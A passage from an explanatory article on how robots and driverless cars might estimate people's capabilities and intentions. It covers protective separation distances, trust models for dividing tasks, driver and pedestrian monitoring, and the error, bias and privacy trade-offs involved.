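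The robot also needs an estimate of its own ability. Chen and colleagues supplied this themselves, setting the chance that their robot would drop the glass at nine in ten. Nobody can give a new robotaxi a comparable figure for injuries until the fleet has driven many millions of miles. If the manufacturer's estimate is too optimistic, a car that calibrates people's trust to that estimate will make them overtrust it. The reply is therefore sound as an aim, but somebody other than the manufacturer would have to check both the rewards and the estimate of the robot's ability.

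### No injuries in the data

None of the researchers mentioned here fitted their models to data that include an injury. Xu's drone was simulated, and the failures Chen and colleagues used for learning were dropped objects in videos. Soh and colleagues avoided "catastrophic" failures so that participants wouldn't lose all trust in the robot. Their virtual car failed by stopping in the wrong place or driving off the road and stopping. Guo and colleagues included harm to a person, but only as a loss of health in a simulation.

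These models could be badly wrong after a real injury. For the participant described earlier, OPTIMo's formula can predict a fall in trust of at most 0.0118 in three seconds. In the formula, the drone crashing into somebody would count the same as the drone losing sight of a road. A later intervention would correct the estimate, but only if the person felt able to step in. Campagna and colleagues cite research in which people who lacked confidence in a robot froze and waited for it to finish. OPTIMo could overestimate the trust of a frightened worker who froze, because the worker hasn't taken over.

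Robotaxi companies may already have better data. Some of their test drivers have been hurt by sudden braking, and the cars presumably record every time a driver takes over. Researchers could compare how readily these drivers took over before the injury and after they returned to work, using uninjured colleagues on similar routes as a control group. The comparison would leave out drivers who never came back, who may have lost the most trust.

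## Models of what a person can do and intends to do

A robot can keep people safe without estimating anything about them, as long as it stops before anyone can reach it. Many industrial robots that share a floor with workers operate this way. The engineers who install them assume the nearest person might walk straight at the robot at any moment. A worker can be careless or distracted without getting hurt, but the robot wastes time and floor space. Researchers have therefore looked for ways a robot could safely rely more on people.

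### A robot that counts on nobody

Engineers call the smallest safe gap between a person and a moving robot the protective separation distance. The method for calculating it comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that work near people. According to Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, the formulas now stand in a binding annex of the main standard for robot installations, ISO 10218-2:2025. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the parts of the calculation. At constant speeds, it comes to

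distance = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z.

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, v_r is the robot's speed, T_r is the time the system takes to react, and T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop. B is how far the robot travels while braking. C is how far part of a body can get into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and Z covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

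Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres a second towards a robot arm moving at 1 metre a second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm stops in another 0.3.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Robot moves while it reacts | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Robot brakes | – | 0.15 |
| Intrusion and measurement error | – | 0.30 |
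| Total | | 1.19 |

More than half of the total comes from assuming that the person is walking straight at the robot. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that another standard, ISO 13855, sets the assumed speeds at 1.6 metres a second for a walking body and 2 for a reaching hand. If the robot moved at half the speed with the same braking force, the arm would stop in half the time and a quarter of the distance, and the gap would shrink to 0.79 metres.

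ISO/TS 15066 also lets engineers use people's actual speeds instead of the worst case. For a slow laboratory arm, *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes that people approach at no more than 0.8 metres a second, which gives a gap of roughly a third of a metre. But a hand can reach much faster than that, so the smaller gap protects only people who stay within the assumed speed.

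The calculation is harder for a humanoid, because how quickly it can stop depends on its balance and where it is in its stride. It may also be walking towards the person. If it needed one second to stop without falling over, the person's part of the distance alone would grow from 0.64 to 1.76 metres.

### What the caution costs

Pagliarani and colleagues point out that a robot that only avoids people may stop too often for the two to work together usefully. In a survey of German companies that install robots, 75 per cent said that safety standards limited what robots could achieve when working with people. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) cites that survey and describes an attempt to recover some of the lost time in two working factories.

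Each factory had a robot that slowed down as people approached and stopped when they entered a protective zone. A larger zone lets the robot move faster because it has more room to brake, but passers-by stop it more often. The best size depends on how many people walk past, which nobody knows when the robot is installed.

Bajrami and colleagues mounted a camera near each robot for several shifts. Their software tracked people's positions and distinguished those working with the robot from those walking by. It then replayed the recorded movements against several possible zones and counted how often each would have stopped the robot. In one factory, the safety distance could shrink from 1.744 to 1.435 metres and still meet the standard. Productivity rose by an average of 9 per cent across the two sites, but with so few sites, some of the gain may have had other causes.

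Laboratory systems have saved more time. Bajrami and colleagues cite one that continuously adjusts the zone and finished its tasks in up to 60.8 per cent less time than a robot with a fixed zone. But these systems usually have a clear view of the person and a rehearsed task, and factories may offer neither.

### Estimating what a person can do

A record of where workers stand doesn't show what any of them can do. In *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*, Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026) explain artificial trust, a machine's trust in a person, with the example of a robot and a person laying a table. If the person often drops the plates, the robot could offer to carry them and leave the cutlery to the person. The researchers searched a decade of research and found 101 studies that built and tested a mathematical model of either artificial trust or people's trust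 in a robot. They describe the field as still at an early stage.

Hebert Azevedo-Sa and co-workers published a model in 2021 that covers both a person's trust in a robot and a robot's trust in a person. It rates how much of each capability a task demands, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how much of each the person or robot has. Trust is the probability that those capabilities meet the task's demands. Because a person's exact capability is unknown, the machine represents it as a range of equally likely values.

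Suppose the software puts a worker's capability for lifting somewhere between 0.4 and 0.8, and a crate demands 0.7. Only values above 0.7 are enough, and they make up a quarter of the range:

trust = (0.8 − 0.7) / (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.25.

The worker then lifts a crate that demands 0.6. The bottom of the range rises to 0.6, and trust in the worker for the heavier crate doubles:

trust = (0.8 − 0.7) / (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.5.

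If a task demands several capabilities, the model multiplies the probabilities that the person has each one. A worker with a 0.5 chance of being strong enough and a 0.8 chance of seeing well enough would have a 0.4 chance of being able to do the task. This calculation is valid only if strength and eyesight are independent, and they may not be when a worker is tired, since tiredness could affect both.

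If the same worker then drops a crate that demands 0.65, the top of the range falls to 0.65 and trust for the 0.7 crate falls to zero. A robot that followed this estimate would never hand over such a crate again, so the worker would have no chance to prove it wrong. Likewise, people who stop using a machine because they distrust it can lose the chance to find out whether they were wrong. For longer records, Azevedo-Sa and co-workers offer a method that fits the range to the person's success rate on many tasks, so a single slip matters less.

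In their main test, which concerned people's trust in a machine, they asked 284 people online to rate how much sensing and processing four driving tasks demanded. Participants watched a simulated car succeed or fail at three of the tasks and rated their trust in it for the fourth. The model's average error was 0.196 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.220 for Soh and colleagues' method and 0.280 for a model similar to OPTIMo.

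They tested artificial trust only in simulation, with an invented worker whose capabilities never changed. The estimates approached the true values as the software observed more tasks. In an example from *Using Trust for Heterogeneous Human-Robot Team Task Allocation* (Ali, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues, 2021), the software learned from 800 tasks. A real worker might become more skilled or injure a shoulder long before finishing that many.

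### Dividing the work

Ali and colleagues propose using these estimates to decide whether a person or a robot should do a task. For each of them, the software calculates

expected reward = trust × (reward for success − cost) + (1 − trust) × (result of failure − cost).

The task goes to the person or robot with the higher figure. The cost is what it takes to use that person or robot, and Ali and colleagues suggest setting it higher for people because they are more flexible and could be doing something else.

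Suppose that lifting the heavy crate earns 10 points and dropping it loses 10. Using the worker subtracts 2 points and using the robot subtracts 1. The robot has a 40 per cent chance of success.

| | Trust | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Worker, before lifting the lighter crate | 0.25 | −7 |
| Worker, after lifting it | 0.50 | −2 |
| Robot | 0.40 | −3 |

One successful lift is enough to move the job from the robot to the worker. But every figure in the table is negative, so the team would do better to leave the crate and fetch a forklift. The proposed rule always picks either the person or the robot, though it should also allow "neither" if dropping the crate could break somebody's foot.

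Ali and colleagues didn't test the proposal with people. They expect the person and the robot to disagree over who should do what, and suggest that the two could negotiate before either starts. Otherwise one may interrupt the other halfway through a task, which is frustrating and, with a heavy crate, could be dangerous.

### When an able person does something else

People who can do a task may still not do it. A worker may be strong enough to lift a crate but refuse because it isn't her job, forget because someone is talking to her, or be busy packing a different order. If there is a 90 per cent chance that she can lift the crate and a 50 per cent chance that she will try, the robot should expect her to lift it only 45 per cent of the time.

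A person's intentions are hard to estimate separately from their capabilities because both affect what the person does. Suppose a robot is helping a woman collect the items on her shopping list but can't see the list, and she has passed over the cleaning fluid three times. She may not need any, or she may be unable to reach it. If the robot's software treats everything as within her reach, it will infer that cleaning fluid isn't on her list, even if she needs it and can't reach it.

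An invented example shows how much this matters. In this example, there is an even chance that the list includes the fluid, and a shopper who wants it and can reach it has a 50 per cent chance of taking it at each opportunity. If she hasn't taken it after three opportunities, software that assumes she can reach it would put the chance that she wants it at 11 per cent. Software that allows an even chance that she can't reach it would put the figure at 36 per cent.

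*Getting to Know One Another* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem with a POMDP, like the model of trust in the bottle-clearing experiment, but here the hidden quantities are the person's goal, what she can do, and what she thinks the robot can do. After every attempt, the software updates its count of successes and failures for that kind of action. It also receives a small reward when the person's understanding of the robot becomes more accurate, which favors actions that show what the robot can't do.

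They tested the model with a real robot and 28 participants, four of whom they later excluded for failing a consistency check. Each participant and the robot took turns collecting cups, sweets and bottles of corrosive cleaner from a table, and only the participant knew the shopping list. The rules barred participants from picking up the cleaner, and the robot couldn't pick up the small sweets. The robot could hover over the sweets to show this, and participants could signal that they wanted the cleaner but couldn't take it.

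Half of the participants worked with this robot, and the other half with one that inferred their goal without modelling anybody's capability. Teams with the full model earned significantly more over the last three of five rounds (p = 0.002). Lee and colleagues also measured trust with a questionnaire, and participants in these teams reported more trust in the robot at the end (p = 0.037). Trust wasn't part of the model, although the model's full name includes the word. Participants' trust seems to have grown because the robot was more useful and easier to understand.

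A person may also mislead a robot on purpose. In 2019 Vinanzi and co-workers gave a humanoid robot a task that psychologists had used with young children. An informant pointed to one of two places where a sticker might be, and the robot then saw where it was. Over several rounds, the software built a small probability model of each informant that linked what the person knew to what the person said. The robot then followed the advice of helpful informants and looked in the other place when a deceptive one pointed, as older children do. It also used its memories of earlier informants to form a first estimate of a stranger, so a robot that had met many deceptive people would begin by distrusting the next person, even if that person was honest.

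In this game the informant always knows where the sticker is, so bad advice must be a lie. On a building site, a colleague who says that a cable is dead may simply be mistaken. A robot should check the cable in either case, but it should not treat a colleague who made a mistake as a liar from then on.

Carolina Centeio Jorge, Catholijn Jonker and Myrthe Tielman have studied which visible behaviour could help a machine judge a teammate. They treat trustworthiness as a combination of whether people can do a task and whether they will. In a study published in 2024, they looked for observable signs of ability, benevolence and integrity in 54 people playing an online game. These signs had some bearing on whether participants proved trustworthy, but participants' strategies and their weighing of costs and benefits mattered more. Someone who ignores a request for help may mean well but think another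 job is worth more points. A robot that treated this as ill will would misjudge her, and would probably do better to change the reward for helping.

### From the laboratory to the factory

There seems to be no published case of a factory using one of these models to set how close a robot may come to a worker. Safety standards make this difficult. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that developers must validate the software used to set a separation distance, including its slowest possible running time and what happens if the hardware fails. They can do this for a laser scanner by measuring its errors on a test bench, but a model of intention is much harder to validate because its errors depend on the person.

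The companies would not have let Bajrami and colleagues try their camera system in working factories if it had controlled the robots. It only recommended a new zone, which a safety engineer then reviewed. A tracking error could make the recommendation worse, but the scanner would still stop the robot when somebody came too close.

Artificial trust could enter factories in the same way. The software could suggest who should carry which crate, while a scanner that doesn't rely on trust in anyone controls when the robot must stop. A wrong estimate of what someone can do might still leave them with a crate they can't lift, but it wouldn't make the robot more likely to hit anyone.

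### Drivers who may have to take over

Cars on public roads already use estimates of what people can do. Some can drive themselves on a motorway while the driver looks away, but may prompt the driver to take over. United Nations Regulation No. 157 sets rules for such cars, and German regulators approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under it in December 2021.

Under the regulation, the car must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. Without them, it must warn the driver, and if the warning goes on for 15 seconds, it must ask the driver to take over. It must normally give the driver at least 10 seconds to respond before it starts bringing itself to a stop. At 130 kilometres an hour, the highest speed the regulation allows, the car would travel about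 360 metres in those 10 seconds.

These checks give the car only part of the information it needs. A driver who blinks and moves her head is probably awake, but she may not know there is a lorry beside her. The regulation assumes she is skilled, presumably because she has a licence. Ali and colleagues cite a study in which calm drivers were more ready to take over than angry ones, so her state of mind may matter too, though concentration could easily look like anger on camera.

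Monitoring is harder for driver-assistance systems, because the driver has to watch the road the whole time. Many systems check only the steering wheel or the direction of the driver's gaze, and in the Ford crashes a brief glance was enough to pass the check. A better check might compare where the driver is looking with what she needs to see. If a car ahead swerves and she doesn't look up, that is good evidence that she isn't ready, even if she looked at the road two seconds ago.

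An estimate also helps only if the car can act on it. If the driver is inattentive, a car that can stop safely by itself can do so, but a driver-assistance system that can't recognise a stopped vehicle may have no better option than to sound a louder alarm.

### Pedestrians who may step out

A robotaxi has seconds to predict what a pedestrian will do. Developers train software to do this on recordings of people moving in traffic. In Waymo's public benchmark, the software receives about one second of each road user's past movement and must predict up to six possible paths over the next eight seconds, with a probability for each.

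Past movement is sometimes a poor guide to intention. Robohub's *Can I trust my robot?* (2016) mentions a driverless car that couldn't determine whether a cyclist balancing on his bike at a junction would go or stay. The problem remains because someone about to move can look almost the same as someone waiting. For a 2019 collection of street videos called PIE, researchers asked volunteers to judge whether each pedestrian wanted to cross. Many people want to cross but wait for a gap, so a car needs to estimate both what they want and what they will do.

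Traffic law takes another approach, which doesn't require a prediction for each person. Austria's road traffic act lets road users trust that others will obey the rules, unless they have reason to think they are dealing with a child, a blind person with a white stick, someone with an obvious physical disability, or a person who plainly can't recognise danger. Drivers must slow down and be ready to brake for these people. German courts apply a similar principle, and German law requires particular care around children and older people.

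A planner, the part of a car's software that chooses its speed and path, can encode this rule as a list of movements to guard against. Suppose somebody is standing 3 metres from the car's path. The car reacts in half a second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. If the person sets off at the worst possible moment, the car must either stop in time or get past first. It can always do one or the other if

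speed ≤ 2 × braking × (time the person needs to reach the path − reaction time).

| What the planner assumes | Time to reach the path | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| An adult will wait, as the law requires | – | The speed limit |
| An adult may walk out at 1.5 metres a second | 2 seconds | 40 miles an hour |
| A child may run out at 3 metres a second | 1 second | 13 miles an hour |

The calculation leaves out the length of the car and the state of the road, so a real planner would have to be more cautious. But it shows how a legal category can change the car's behaviour without an estimate of what the individual child intends. The planner could treat a gap between parked cars outside a school as if a child were behind it, which might have slowed the Waymo in Santa Monica.

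The rule can't be absolute. A child standing 1.5 metres from the car's path could reach it in half a second, before the brakes had begun to work, so no speed above zero would be safe. A car that followed the rule strictly could never drive down a narrow street with children on the pavement. Its developers would have to assume something about the children, such as that a child holding a parent's hand is less likely to run. IEEE 2846, an industry standard from 2022, deals with which assumptions about other road users such safety models should include. If developers publish the values they choose, regulators can dispute them, which is much harder with a prediction made inside a neural network.

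A car's caution can also change how pedestrians behave. The planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball argued in 2018 that people would step in front of driverless cars more freely once they knew the cars would yield. A car that never counts on people to stay out of its way would then have to stop more and more often, and people would rely entirely on its brakes and sensors.

### Errors in both directions

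A machine can rely on people too much or too little. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose using thermal cameras to tell workers from automated carts, so that a robot could keep working at speed when a cart comes near. Mistaking a worker for a cart could kill the worker, whereas the reverse mistake delays the robot by a few seconds. Clothing and helmets hide much of a person's body heat, so the system should assume that anything it can't identify is a person.

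Checks on drivers involve a similar compromise. Suppose a driver is unfit to take over at one check in 200, and a monitor catches 95 per cent of these cases but wrongly flags 2 per cent of fit drivers. In 10,000 checks, it would flag about 48 unfit drivers, miss two or three, and flag 199 fit ones. Four out of five warnings would be needless, even though the monitor sounds accurate. Drivers who get many needless warnings may learn to silence them, as the Tesla drivers did by nudging the wheel.

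A car needs to be almost certain that a pedestrian won't step out before it passes her without slowing, because hitting her would be far worse than slowing down for nothing. If it would be 10,000 times as bad, the car should slow whenever the chance that she will step out exceeds 1 in 10,000. Software can easily produce an estimate that small, but the estimate is hard to check. By the rule of thumb used earlier for the Digit 5's injury rate, developers would have to watch about 30,000 similar pedestrians without one stepping out. They could do this for adults at a red light, but hardly for children on scooters beside an ice-cream van.

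Pagliarani and colleagues list inaccurate prediction of people's movements among the ways an active safety system can fail. They propose checking the software's predictions against what happens. If it predicts a safety margin that should hold 99 per cent of the time, the real margin should be smaller than predicted in no more than 1 per cent of trials. A robot that meets a thousand people a day could pass this test and still overestimate its margin ten times a day. It would need a margin large enough to absorb most of those errors, and a safe way to stop when the margin is too small.

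### Unequal treatment and privacy

These errors may affect some people more than others. In 2023 Li and co-workers tested eight pedestrian-detection programs from published research and found that they missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. Commercial cars combine cameras with other sensors and may do much better. If they don't, a rule requiring special care around children will often fail, because the car can't apply it to a child it hasn't detected.

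Driver monitors can also treat people unequally. In 2022 a Chinese driver complained that his XPeng car kept mistaking his small eyes for sleepiness. Vinanzi and colleagues mention shop robots that could use estimates of trust to pick out suspicious behaviour. If developers trained such a robot on guards' past decisions, it would probably repeat the guards' prejudices, and a customer it followed would have no easy way to challenge the estimate.

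A robot's model of what a worker can do could turn a bad first day into a lasting disadvantage. If a new worker drops two crates and the robot then gives her easier tasks, she has fewer chances to show that she has improved. The robot could occasionally offer her a harder task when failure would do no harm, and discard her results after a few months.

Learning about individuals also means keeping records about them. European Union rules require new cars to have systems that warn drowsy or distracted drivers, but the systems may not pass the data to third parties and must delete it immediately after use. Immediate deletion works for a system that only detects whether the driver is awake now. A robot's model of what each worker can do depends on stored observations, such as who drops things. An employer could use those records to decide whom to dismiss, even if engineers built the model to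 prevent injuries.

Bajrami and colleagues found only two factories willing to test their system, partly because companies were uncertain about data protection and didn't want to reopen a safety assessment they had already passed. Yet the system needs only a map of where people stand, which it can build without anyone's name. A robot that estimates each worker's strength or honesty would presumably face much stronger objections.

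### People who learn that a machine distrusts them

Being distrusted can make people less cooperative. In an economic experiment that Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld published in 2006, participants could either force a partner to hand over a minimum amount or leave the choice to the partner. Most partners gave less when they were forced, apparently because they took the requirement as a sign of distrust. The participants were all people, and a worker may mind less when a robot rates her poorly than when a colleague does, though she may mind more if she suspects that her manager can see the robot's rating.

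The experiments with robots offer little evidence either way. Lee and colleagues asked participants whether they felt the robot trusted them, and found no significant difference between the two robots. But neither robot took work away from anyone because of a low estimate. In the table-laying example, someone who keeps dropping plates might be relieved when the robot offers to carry them, or might be insulted and stop helping.

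The reason a robot gives for taking over a task could affect how the person responds. A robot carrying plates might say "these are heavy, so I'll take them" or "you dropped the last two," and both may come from the same estimate of what the person can do. The first is about the plates rather than the person and is more polite, but it hides that the robot is keeping a record. Researchers could test the effect of the explanation by having a robot take over the same task from everyone and randomly varying what it says, with one version that shows people their record and lets them correct it. They should also measure whether people keep clear of the robot afterwards, since a worker who resents being distrusted might start ignoring its warnings.
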